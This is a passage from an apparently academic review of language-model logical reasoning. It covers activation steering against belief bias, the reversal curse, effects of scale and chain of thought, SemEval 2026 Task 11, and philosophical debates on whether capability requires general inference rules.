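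### Steering with the right answers

Bertolazzi and colleagues made their vectors without telling the model which arguments were valid. Other methods use the correct answers and achieve larger gains, but those gains are harder to interpret. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's activations on the training arguments it judged correctly and subtracted the average on those it judged wrongly. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations while it judged new arguments.

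This raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 58.17% to 73.56%, but no tested multiple of the vector helped Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5-3B. Adding the vector generally made a model more accurate on invalid arguments, and subtracting it made a model more accurate on valid ones. The vector seems to have worked largely by making one answer more likely, whatever the argument.

Valentino and colleagues therefore choose the steering direction separately for each argument. Their method, K-CAST, compares the activations for a new argument with stored activations from training arguments whose validity is known. If most of the nearest stored activations came from valid arguments, it steers the model towards answering "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 77.79% to 92.60%, while Qwen2.5-3B's stayed at about 85%.

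K-CAST works as a classifier that overrides the model's answers. Its success with Llama shows that the activations held information about validity that the model didn't fully use in its answers. But the classifier may have learned to recognise valid forms from the labelled examples, so the gain is not evidence that the model had already identified which arguments were valid.

Valentino and colleagues also report large falls in the content effect, but they define it differently. They average the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the gap between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. If both gaps are absolute values, a model that judged only by plausibility and a model that called every argument valid would both score 50 points. Their scores partly measure a general preference for one answer and can't be compared with Bertolazzi and colleagues' CE.

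Maraia and colleagues tried to make a model process an argument in words as it would process the same argument in letters. For each of several middle layers, they trained a small network to predict the activations for "All X need Y" from those for "All flowers need water". If a is the model's activation and â the prediction, the steered activation is

(1 − α) a + α â

Here α is the steering strength, which increases along the text up to a set maximum. A maximum between 0.4 and 0.6 usually worked best. The researchers scored each model by multiplying its accuracy by 1 minus the accuracy gap between agreeing and conflicting arguments. For example, a model with 80% accuracy and a 30-point gap would score 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%. The unsteered scores in the table are averages over three data splits, while the other scores come from one split.

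| Model | Unsteered | Chain of thought | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 81.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8% | 69.9% | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2% | 34.3% | 88.1% | 94.8% |

Steering seems to do more than remove the influence of content, because Qwen2.5-7B judged about 96% of arguments in words correctly after steering, compared with 83% of arguments in letters without it. The extra accuracy probably came from the training labels, because the researchers trained the steering networks to match arguments in letters that the model had judged correctly and to avoid those of opposite validity. When they trained separate networks for valid and invalid arguments and used the true label to choose between them, accuracy reached nearly 100%, so the networks could evidently make the model give whichever verdict matched the label.

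However, the networks had learned more than English wording. Maraia and colleagues trained them only on English, yet the average score of six models rose from 47.8% to 85.6% on French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese, and from 52.0% to 68.4% on Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

The improvement carried over less reliably to other kinds of problem. The simpler steering method of Valentino and colleagues raised accuracy on ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, by 4 points for the small Llama model but lowered it by 10 for Gemma 2 9B. Maraia and colleagues found that stronger steering reduced scores on factual questions, as expected of a method that suppresses content. Users can switch steering off for such questions, but then a person or a program has to identify which questions call for pure logic.

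### Where the alignment might come from

None of these experiments explains why a model would come to represent validity and plausibility in similar ways. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that it happens because most valid arguments in training text also have true premises, so a model would see few valid arguments like the one about golden toasters. They offer no measurements of training text to support this.

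Researchers could test the conjecture by training similar models on text with different proportions of valid arguments that have false premises. If the conjecture is right, models trained on more of these arguments should have less similar vectors and a smaller content effect. If the vectors are instead similar because people use "valid" loosely to mean "true" or "reasonable", adding these arguments might help less than changing how the text uses the word. Researchers could also use these models for the experiment on copied errors that Lampinen and colleagues proposed.

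## What model size and step-by-step reasoning change

More parameters, more training text and more computation before each answer have made language models better at many tasks, but they affect the reversal curse and content effects differently. A model has trouble recalling the fact it needs to answer a reversed question, whereas the premises of a logical argument are already in the prompt.

### More parameters and more text

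Berglund and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 model was no better than the smallest at reversing invented facts, even when they compared log-probabilities. The one-step calculation for a small model suggests that this is because extra parameters let a model store more facts but don't change what a training step on "A then B" rewards. A much larger model might still behave differently, but this mechanism gives no reason to expect it.

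More training text can hide the failure by stating facts in both orders. Suppose that each text mentioning a fact has a chance q of putting B before A, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n texts does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 2%, the result depends heavily on how often people write about the fact:

| Texts that mention the fact | Chance that at least one reverses it |
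|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% |

A model may need to see a fact stated in reverse several times before it can recall it in that direction, which would widen the gap between famous and obscure facts. A larger collection of text also adds obscure facts, many of which appear only once or twice. Scores on a fixed list of celebrities could therefore rise year after year while models still failed to reverse most of what they had read about less famous people.

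More text could also teach a model to reverse facts in general if the text stated enough facts in both orders, but experiments by Wang and Sun and by Coda-Forno and colleagues gave opposite results.

### Searching for the answer in the stored direction

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can also handle a reversed question by proposing possible answers, recalling what it knows about each in the trained order, and stopping when a fact matches the question.

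Suppose a model has learned from name-first sentences that Ann Reed directed *Harbour*, Ben Shaw directed *The Orchard* and Cara Holt directed *Night Ferry*. A user asks who directed *Night Ferry*, and the model cannot produce the name directly. It could write the following instead:

| Text the model writes | What this step requires |
|---|---|
| Directors include Ann Reed, Ben Shaw and Cara Holt. | Proposing names that fit the word "directed" |
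| Ann Reed directed *Harbour*. | Recall in the trained order |
| Ben Shaw directed *The Orchard*. | Recall in the trained order |
| Cara Holt directed *Night Ferry*. | Recall in the trained order |
| The answer is Cara Holt. | Reversing a fact that is now in context |

The last step is easy because the model has written the fact into its own context, where models reverse facts reliably. The whole procedure is a rough, written-out version of the Bayes' rule calculation that the four-token model could not do within a single prediction:

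P(A | B) = P(A) P(B | A) / Σₖ P(k) P(B | k)

P(B | A) and P(B | k) on the right are probabilities of a film given a name, which is the direction the model has stored. P(k) corresponds to how likely the model is to generate candidate k.

If there are N candidates and the model tries them in random order, it needs (N + 1)/2 checks on average. The table is based on an assumed 20 tokens per check.

| Candidates | Average checks | Average tokens |
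|---|---|---|
| 4 (a multiple-choice question) | 2.5 | 50 |
| 30 (one group of Berglund and colleagues' invented people) | 15.5 | 310 |
| 1,000 (their list of celebrities) | 500.5 | About 10,000 |
| 100,000 (Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies) | 50,000.5 | About 1,000,000 |

By comparison, writing a 20-token reversal of each of 100,000 facts before training would take 2 million tokens, about as many as two of these searches.

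Errors also accumulate as the list grows. If a check produces a false match once in a thousand times, a search through 30 names will rarely go wrong, but a search through 100,000 will produce about 100 false matches. Such errors are likely because the model can copy the film's title from the prompt into a statement about the wrong director. Lin and colleagues saw something similar when a model wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and then chose him.

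Clues such as a director's country and decade can leave the model fewer names to check, and an index such as the Bible's verse numbers removes the need for a list. Otherwise, the model must still generate the right name, which is easiest when the answer is famous. An obscure composer might never make the list. The Tom Cruise question suits this method because any list of film stars is likely to include him, even if people rarely write about his mother.

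The method is also much harder to use on description-first facts. If a model has learned only that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, and a user asks what Hawthorne is known for, the model would have to guess the title before it could check it. This is harder than guessing a person's name because the number of possible titles is practically unlimited.

How well reasoning models do this with facts in their weights still has to be tested. The 32-token limit in Jeon and colleagues' test of Qwen-3.5 left room for one or two checks at most. A better test would fine-tune a reasoning model on invented facts in one order, then vary the number of plausible candidates and how much the model can write while reasoning. If the model relied on search, its accuracy would fall as the candidates multiplied and recover when it could write more. If it had learned to reverse the facts directly,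 the number of candidates would affect its accuracy much less.

### Larger models and logical judgement

Model size helps more with logic than with reversal. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 models on syllogisms and found that larger models were more logical than both smaller ones and people. Even the largest made systematic errors. The order of the terms affected their answers, though it doesn't affect validity, and they drew confident but wrong conclusions from certain syllogisms that also mislead people.

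The improvement may not have been steady. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026) reports that the highest accuracy in that study, about 75%, came from PaLM 2 Small rather than PaLM 2 Large.

Models that are better at logic also don't necessarily show a smaller content effect. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the largest models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, still showed a large effect when it answered directly.

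Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) compared several sizes within the same model families in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably" and "might", and turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. For example, "Savir will probably be at the party" implies "Savir might be at the party", but the reverse doesn't follow. They also asked negated versions, such as "Is it false that...?", which swap the right answers.

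Answer bias here means a model's accuracy when the right answer is "yes" minus its accuracy when the right answer is "no". A model that always answered "yes" would score 1. The smallest Qwen 3 model came close, with 94% accuracy when the right answer was "yes" and under 10% when it was "no". This bias is hard to see from the model's overall accuracy of 54.8%.

The table lists each family's results from the smallest model to the largest. The last column gives the lower of two accuracies, on valid and on invalid inferences, counting only questions without negation.

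| Family | Size in parameters | Size of answer bias | Lower accuracy, no negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 0.16, 0.74, 0.19, 0.02, 0.03 | 46%, 10%, 28%, 45%, 71% |
| Gemma 4 | E2B, E4B, 12B, 31B | 0.66, 0.19, 0.13, 0.20 | 45%, 65%, 74%, 98% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 0.84, 0.53, 0.57, 0.28, 0.39, 0.17 | 3%, 14%, 47%, 39%, 47%, 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.39, 0.82, 0.73 | 0%, 13%, 35% |

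Answer bias tended to fall with size in three of the four families, but not steadily in any of them. DeepSeek-R1 seems to be the exception, but the rise in its bias score from 7 to 14 billion parameters is weak evidence about the effect of size. Its smallest model gave no clear answer to 61.5% of the questions, and Hasan and colleagues counted these responses as wrong whichever answer was right, which kept the model's bias score low. Nearly all the clear answers it did give were "yes".

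A low bias can also come from guessing. The smallest Gemma 3 model had a bias of 0.16, but its overall accuracy was exactly 50%. The last column better shows whether a model can both accept valid inferences and reject invalid ones. The largest model scores higher there than the smallest in every family, although only Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-R1 improve with every increase in size.

Hasan and colleagues report lower figures in their headline result, with only nine of the 29 models scoring above 50% on both "yes" and "no" questions. This result includes negated questions such as "Does it not follow that...?", on which the models averaged 29.2%. In English, a person who thinks the conclusion follows might well answer "yes" to such a question, which the researchers count as wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" but 17.5% when it used "not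 correct" or "not valid". The researchers acknowledge the ambiguity, which makes the questions without negation better evidence of the models' logical ability.

Most of these problems are about people going to parties and meetings, so neither answer is more believable. One pair of problems shows a content effect. Two events can each be probable without it being probable that both happen. For example, if two independent events each have a 60% chance, the chance of both is only 36%. Qwen3-14B rejected the invalid inference every time when it was about two people attending the same event, but only 4% of the time when it was about one person who would probably attend an event and would probably give a presentation.

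The second conclusion is more plausible, since people who present at an event normally attend it, which may be why the model accepted it. Qwen3-32B still showed a difference, rejecting the first version in 83% of cases and the second in 59%. Gemma 4 31B rejected both versions every time.

### More training on logic

More training text could weaken or strengthen content effects, because it brings more worked logic problems but also more ordinary writing in which most statements are believable. Dong and colleagues tested the effect of extra examples in a much simpler system, an image network called Euler Net. It takes pictures of circles that represent the premises of a syllogism, with one circle inside another for "all A are B", and outputs the relation that follows.

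Euler Net reached 99.8% accuracy on test pictures made in the same way as its 80,000 training pictures, but 56% when the circles had random sizes and positions. Repeatedly finding pictures it got wrong and adding them to the training data raised accuracy to 97.8%. On a final set of 14,000 problems covering all 24 valid types of syllogism, the network scored 100% on eight types but only 76% overall. More data therefore helped a great deal with pictures like those in the training data, but a different selection of problems revealed errors that the earlier score did not reflect.

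Dong and colleagues conclude that no amount of training data can make trained systems, including language models, as reliable as symbolic logic. One of their arguments is that a language model can't give two different next words a probability of 100% each, even when both lead to valid conclusions. For example, "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply both "all A are C" and the weaker "some A are C", but the model's probabilities for "all" and "some" can't add up to more than 100%.

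This limits the model when it completes a sentence, but not when it judges an argument. When asked about each conclusion separately, a model can answer "valid" with near certainty both times. The researchers also argue that learning stops once accuracy reaches 100%. But in ordinary language-model training, the loss keeps falling as the right answer becomes more probable, even if the model already ranks it first.

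### Step-by-step reasoning about arguments

Written reasoning suits syllogisms better than reversed questions because checking a syllogism takes a small, fixed amount of work. A syllogism mentions three classes, so everything belongs to one of eight groups, depending on which of the classes it falls into. Each group either has members or is empty, which gives 256 possible arrangements. A model doesn't have to list them all to reject an argument, since one arrangement with true premises and a false conclusion is enough.

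Chain of thought reduced the content effect in the models Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, though in other tests the reasoning itself brought in outside knowledge. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of this training in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, using problems on which textbook logic and everyday judgement sometimes disagree.

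Researchers wrote 200 problems covering ten patterns of inference and gave them to four reasoning models and three ordinary chat models, all with open weights. The ordinary models used chain of thought. The table shows how often the models' answers matched everyday judgement.

| Example | Valid in textbook logic? | Acceptable in everyday reasoning? | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
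| It is raining. If it rains, the ground is wet. So the ground is wet. | Yes | Yes | 100% | 99.2–100% |
| You must tell the truth. So you must tell the truth or lie. | Yes | No | 2.5–22.5% | 25.0–66.7% |
| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | No | Yes | 12.1–40.0% | 47.9–92.9% |
| It is raining. So it is raining and cold. | No | No | 100% | 80.8–100% |

The second argument is valid in textbook logic because telling the truth is one way to "tell the truth or lie". People reject it because the conclusion sounds like permission to lie. Where the two standards differed, the reasoning models gave the textbook answer 67% to 84% of the time, compared with 30% to 34% for the ordinary models.

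Two pairs of models help isolate the effect of training because each pair shares a base model. The reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 gave the textbook answer to 67% of the disputed problems, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. For Qwen3, the figures were 72% and 32%.

The difference seems to lie partly in which standard a model applies by default. When Ozeki and colleagues told the models to use strict formal logic, the ordinary Qwen3 model gave the textbook answer 97.5% of the time and the ordinary Olmo model 92%, so both could evidently apply the rules without special training in reasoning. Llama 3.3 reached only 44%. When told to answer as people naturally would, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models still gave the textbook answer to almost half of the disputed problems.

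These results don't directly measure belief bias, because the researchers didn't hold an argument's form fixed while changing its plausibility. They also didn't check the everyday labels against the judgements of a large group of people. Textbook logic isn't the only formal standard, either. Relevance logic, for instance, requires a connection between premises and conclusion and rejects some arguments the researchers labelled valid. The study does show that training for reasoning moves a model's default towards classical rules, which should help when judging an argument by its form.

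### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

Dong and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano on all 256 forms of the syllogism. They asked each model whether the premises and conclusion could all be true together, and examined both its verdict and its explanation. Each form appeared with ordinary words, joined words such as "City_Socrates", single letters and long random strings.

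| Terms | GPT-5-nano: right verdict | Right verdict and explanation | GPT-5: right verdict | Right verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 250 | 160 | 255 | 239 |
| Joined words | 252 | 230 | 255 | 234 |
| Single letters | 250 | 226 | 251 | 236 |
| Random strings | 247 | 222 | 256 | 231 |

The verdicts alone are less impressive than they seem, because a model could get 91% of them right by always answering that the statements could be true together. Only 24 of the 256 forms are valid, and each has a counterpart whose conclusion contradicts the premises. That answer is therefore wrong for 24 forms and right for the other 232. GPT-5 still did much better than this, making at most five errors.

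In each row, between 15 and 25 of GPT-5's right verdicts came with a wrong explanation. With random strings, it got every verdict right and 25 explanations wrong. The choice of words had little effect on GPT-5-nano's verdicts but a large effect on its explanations. It got 90 explanations wrong with ordinary words and 24 with single letters.

The paper doesn't describe how the researchers graded the explanations, so it is unclear how serious the mistakes were. An explanation also may not reflect how a model reached its verdict. GPT-5 may have used a sound method and described it badly, or it may have recognised the form of the argument and then made up a reason. In either case, a correct verdict doesn't mean that the explanation is correct.

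GPT-5's best rate of right verdicts with right explanations was 93.4%, up from 82.4% for GPT-4o and 46.9% for GPT-3.5 in an earlier study by the same researchers. The results don't show how much of this improvement came from size, training data or reasoning, because OpenAI changed more than one of them between models. The GPT-5 study also didn't compare believable conclusions with unbelievable ones, so the high scores don't rule out a remaining belief bias.

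### Changing an earlier answer

Reasoning often requires giving up a conclusion when new information arrives. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested it with conversations about made-up words. A conversation might state that deraw things are normally atool and that the kitylu is deraw, so the model concludes that the kitylu is atool. If the conversation then adds that the kitylu is an exception, the model should withdraw that conclusion.

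The researchers looked at cases where a model had just answered "yes". They compared its accuracy after information that supported this answer with its accuracy after information that undermined it, and called the difference the bias gap. The table covers reasoning from general rules with exceptions.

| Model | Bias gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.67 |
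| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 |

Turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode almost eliminated the gap, and because the model was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that longer reasoning helped. But GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had a gap as large as Qwen3-32B's with thinking off. In 95.4% of cases it correctly identified that the new information weakened the conclusion, but it gave the right answer about the conclusion itself in only 20.3%. Its gap disappeared on a different kind of problem, in which members of a category inherit its properties unless something blocks the inheritance.

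Size didn't reliably reduce the gap either. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate overall than the 8B version but had a larger gap on these problems. Gemma 4 31B, which isn't a dedicated reasoning model, had a small gap.

Sadhu and colleagues interpret the gap as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. A simpler tendency to answer "yes" could also produce the gap, since a model that always did so would have a gap of 1. The gap for Qwen3-32B without thinking rose to 0.82 when the researchers asked about the effect of the new information before asking about the conclusion.

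This bias differs from belief bias in syllogisms because the made-up words have no meaning for the model to recall, so its only "prior belief" is the answer it gave earlier in the conversation. The results show that a model can have trouble setting aside an earlier conclusion even when nothing stored in its weights supports it.

### Leaving the logic to a program

A developer can also run a separate program that applies the logical rules. This approach appeared in Task 11 of the 2026 SemEval, a series of shared tests for language-processing systems. The task asked entrants to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of plausibility. The training examples were all in English, but two of the four subtasks covered twelve languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. Two subtasks also added irrelevant premises and asked entrants to identify the relevant premises.

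The organisers measured the content effect as Valentino and colleagues did, by averaging the accuracy gaps for plausibility and for validity. SemEval's description of the task says that the ranking would divide accuracy by this figure, which is impossible when the content effect is zero. The formula in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a report by one of the entrants, avoids the problem:

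score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

In Bertolazzi and colleagues' results, for example, Qwen2.5-32B without chain of thought had an accuracy of 81.62%, and the two kinds of gap averaged 34.8 points. Its score is about 18 if the content effect is measured in percentage points and about 63 if it is measured as a fraction. When measured in percentage points, a content effect of just 1 would cut the score by about 40%. A system with perfect accuracy and no content effect scores 100 with either unit.

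One of the training examples shows how a symbolic program can avoid the bias. It argues that not all canines are fish, that no fish are mammals, and that therefore every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. Translated into logical notation, with C for canines, F for fish and M for mammals, it reads:

∃x (C(x) ∧ ¬F(x))

∀x (F(x) → ¬M(x))

Therefore ∀x (C(x) → M(x))

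A theorem prover or similar program can test whether the conclusion could be false when both premises are true. Here it could, as in a world containing a single thing that is C but neither F nor M. The program doesn't use the meanings of the letters, so the plausibility of the conclusion can't affect the result.

A lookup table can check ordinary syllogisms without a prover. Each of the three statements takes one of four forms ("all", "no", "some" and "some... not"), which gives 64 combinations, and the terms in the premises can appear in four arrangements, so 256 entries cover every case. The designer has to decide whether "all A are B" implies that some A exist, because nine of the 24 valid forms depend on that assumption. A prover using modern logic would reject those nine unless the designer added that assumption as a premise.

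The entrants used formal logic in different ways. The UFAL-CUNI system used a language model to translate each argument into logic and a theorem prover to judge it. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that converted arguments into a standard logical form and parsed them with fixed rules. The team reports a top-five rank in every subtask. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, combined five classifiers built from three language models and used a logic solver only to break ties, so the solver can't correct a bias that all five classifiers share.

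Content can still affect the translation. A language model given "not all canines are fish" might write "no canines are fish", because this matches the facts it learned in training. It might also add a fact the argument never stated, as happened in the chain of thought about birds and cows. The prover would then correctly judge the translated argument, which differs from the original.

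## What the failures imply about capability without general inference rules

A system that passes its logic to a theorem prover still relies on rules of inference, even though a separate program holds them. The harder question is whether language models working alone show that a capable system can do without such rules. The argument that they do has three steps:

1. Some language models are highly capable.
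2. Those models fail at elementary inferences, such as the step from "A is B" to "B is A".
3. So high capability does not require those inferences.

One highly capable system that lacks an ability is enough to prove that high capability doesn't require it. But the capability and the failure have to belong to the same system, and the conclusion depends on what exactly the system lacks:

- It may lack the rule, and so be unable to make the inference at all.
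- It may have the rule but be unable to use it on facts stored in its weights.
- It may use the rule on some subject matter and not on other subject matter.
- It may use the rule when it works through a problem, but not when it answers at once.

A capable system shows that capability doesn't require an inference rule only if it lacks that rule. If it has the rule but fails to apply it in some cases, it shows only that capability doesn't require applying the rule in those cases.

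### Whether one system is both capable and failing

Mathematics provides clear evidence of capability. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of 43 research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score on an earlier version, in July 2025, was about 5%.

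The experiments on the two failures used other models. GPT-3, which scored about 0% on reversed facts, was released in 2020, and few people would now call it highly capable. Qwen-3.5 is much newer and did almost as badly, but it had almost no room to reason before answering. The study of how GPT-5 judges syllogisms didn't measure belief bias.

This mismatch is less serious for the reversal curse, because the likely cause is left-to-right training on facts stated in one order, and greater capability doesn't remove that cause. It is more serious for belief bias, because the most capable models may no longer show much of it.

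A model could score well on research-level mathematics problems without being able to reverse the facts in its weights. These problems take many steps, and a model that writes out its working has every earlier step in context, where reversing a statement is easy. But it could hardly score well if it regularly confused a statement with its converse, because that mistake ruins most proofs.

### Operations over variables

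Some critics of neural networks hold that thought needs general rules that apply to anything. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn based their case on what they called systematicity. Nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could have such gaps, because they would have learned each phrase separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought has no such gaps either, because the thoughts that the two sentences express have the same parts in a different arrangement. They call a mind with arbitrary gaps "punctate" and hold that no such minds exist.

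Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also do so when the sentence lists three people or four. On the classical theory, the mind applies operations to structured symbols, and one operation covers all these cases. In the neural networks of the 1980s, a separate unit could represent each premise, and nothing made the network treat similar premises alike. A designer could choose to build only networks that make all these inferences, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that a theory of mind must also specify a mechanism that ensures this.

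In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that networks without explicit variables cannot freely extend a universal relationship beyond the cases their training examples cover. An example of a rule with variables is "if x is y's mother, then y is x's child", which works whoever x and y are. In 2023, Marcus wrote that he saw the reversal curse as confirmation of his argument, because a model's training text must contain a vast number of symmetrical relationships, and yet the model still fails on a new one.

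He also writes that Fodor and Pylyshyn directly anticipated the result, but the match is looser than he suggests. Their main example is about being able to think both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", and the first does not imply the second. Their remarks on inference fit better. They imagine a mind that can simplify only those premises it "acquired on Tuesdays", which they consider an absurd possibility that neural networks allow. Language models come close to this, because they can reverse a premise given in the prompt but usually not one learned in training.

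Marcus's diagnosis explains GPT-3's scores near zero but not its scores near 100%. If the model had no operation over variables, it should also have failed to reverse a sentence about Daphne Barrington in its prompt, since she is invented and no earlier training text described her. Marcus attributes such successes to matching a template, and argues that a model that has an abstraction in one setting should be able to use it in another. But a template with a slot for any name is much like an operation over a variable, so the disagreement is about how widely the model can apply it.

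A conventional program with explicit variables can have the same one-way difficulty. Suppose it stores mothers' names in a table indexed by their children's names. It finds Tom Cruise's mother in one step, but to find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son it must check every entry or build a second table. A rule linking mothers to children doesn't help until the program has found the right entry. The reversal curse alone is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks variables.

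Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reject the assumption that neural networks must do without structured representations, and point to many attempts to build them in. *Systematicity redux* describes Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma for this reply: a network that can't explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of the mind, but one that explains it by implementing a language of thought, an inner system of structured symbols, is no alternative to the classical theory.

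If language models have learned to implement such symbols for text in their context, they are not a counterexample to Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory or an example of capability without rules. There is too little evidence from inside models to decide this. The best-studied circuit for syllogisms is in GPT-2 Medium, and it seems to work by suppressing a repeated term rather than by applying a general rule about "all".

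### Facts that a system cannot reach

The reversal curse may be a failure to access information. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, begin with the "reverse phone books" that hackers prized in the early 1980s. These had the same listings as ordinary phone books but were sorted by number, so a hacker could quickly look up who had a given number. Human memory can also give access in only one direction. In their example, Jack immediately says that Beatrice Ogden is the person in apartment 23-H when someone asks how he knows her, but he can't answer when asked for the name of the person in 23-H.

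It is hard to say whether Jack believes that Ogden lives in 23-H. If he does, an ordinary theory of belief implies that he can answer both questions, and if he doesn't, it implies that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of his mind must specify which information is available under which conditions. They do this with an "access table". The following one uses the results of Lin and colleagues for chat models that learned name-first facts about invented people:

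| Condition | Access to the fact |
|---|---|
| Given the name, asked for the description | Nearly always |
| Given the description, asked for the name | Almost never |
| Given the description and four names to choose from | Often |

On this view, the models fail because they lack access to a premise, not because they misapply a rule. Inferring "B is A" requires the premise "A is B", and a question that mentions only B doesn't make that premise available. The failure therefore isn't evidence that the models lack the rule.

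Elga and Rayo discuss the worry that a table with very specific conditions would list what a subject does without explaining it. The table for the chat models avoids this because three rows summarise their behaviour on many facts. But it doesn't explain why the rows differ. Elga and Rayo deliberately leave out the mechanism so that the same kind of table can describe minds with quite different designs.

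The access view also suggests that the model has one piece of information that it can reach by only one route. But Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that even models that had learned to reverse facts stored the two directions separately. If so, a failing model may not have stored the second direction at all. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts fragmented belief with another account of limited access, based on how a thinker processes representations. The phone book seems closer to that account, because it is a single list that takes work to search backwards.

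A harsher reading is that a one-way fact isn't a belief. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich separates beliefs from other mental states that help cause them. He holds that beliefs are open to consciousness and "inferentially integrated", meaning that a person can readily combine them with other beliefs to reach new conclusions. A one-way fact is poorly integrated because the model can produce it only after one kind of cue. If it doesn't qualify as a belief, the model has no belief to reason from, so it isn't failing to see what its beliefs imply.

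### Human reasoning as the example

Lampinen and colleagues accept that ideal abstract reasoning means operating on variables that can stand for anything. They point out that people, arguably the best-known examples of general intelligence, fall well short of this ideal. In their view, abstract reasoning comes in degrees and depends on content in both people and models.

People do research mathematics, and they also accept bad arguments for conclusions they believe. They are therefore a highly capable system that certainly shows the failure, which the argument from language models lacks. So high capability can't require a person to judge every argument by its form alone. This would be true even if no language model had ever shown a content effect.

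Marcus resists comparisons with human error. He wouldn't want a calculator to be slower and less accurate at 999.252 × 13.1 than at 100 × 13 just because a person would be. This is a reasonable standard for a computer, but comparisons with people are still relevant to what capability requires.

A better objection is that people do their most demanding reasoning with help. Mathematicians use notation, write out proofs and check one another's work. Even academic mathematicians often fail the abstract selection task, but the same confusion between a rule and its converse would seldom survive in a published proof. The human example therefore shows that a reasoner can be capable even if content affects its unaided inferences, but not that it could succeed without any way to prevent this when it matters.

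### What limited agents need not infer

No agent with a finite memory can draw every conclusion that its beliefs imply. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) distinguishes implication from reasoning, which he defines as changing one's beliefs. Modus ponens states that p and "if p then q" imply q. It doesn't require someone who believes both premises to start believing q. If q is absurd, it may be better to give up a premise.

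Even a true conclusion may not be worth adding to one's beliefs. The belief p entails "p or q", "p or r" and so on without end, and storing them all would leave no room for anything useful. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) calls the principle against storing such trivial consequences Clutter Avoidance. It describes how Harman used the principle against logical closure, the view that people ought to believe all the logical consequences of their beliefs.

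Clutter Avoidance could justify not storing reversed facts, although one reversal per fact would only double the number of entries. A model's inability to produce the reversal on request needs a different justification. Harman distinguishes explicit beliefs from implicit ones, such as those that explicit beliefs obviously imply. Most people have never considered the sum 10,002 + 1, but they implicitly believe that it is 10,003 and will give that answer at once. A model that has learned "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" only in that order has no comparable ability to say who composed it. Harman also accepts in *Change in View* that people can have reason to believe something because their beliefs immediately imply it, and when a user asks the question, the conclusion is no longer clutter.

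Christopher Cherniak considered how much inference an agent must manage to be rational at all. Cherniak (1983) contrasts "minimal" with "ideal" rationality and criticises philosophers for idealising the agent's memory, because the real structure of memory affects basic philosophical questions. According to his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*, a minimally rational agent can miss distant consequences of its beliefs, but it reliably makes straightforward inferences when the need arises, and it avoids blatant contradictions. Reversing an identity is one of the most straightforward inferences, so a model with the reversal curse falls short of this standard for the facts in its weights.

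However, an agent can fail at one kind of inference and still be rational. Cherniak, in *Feasible Inferences*, proposes that the logical ability a rational agent needs has a "cluster structure", in which the agent must be able to make some inferences but no particular one is compulsory. Any broad version of the argument therefore has a gap, because a capable system might manage without any one rule of inference but not without all of them.

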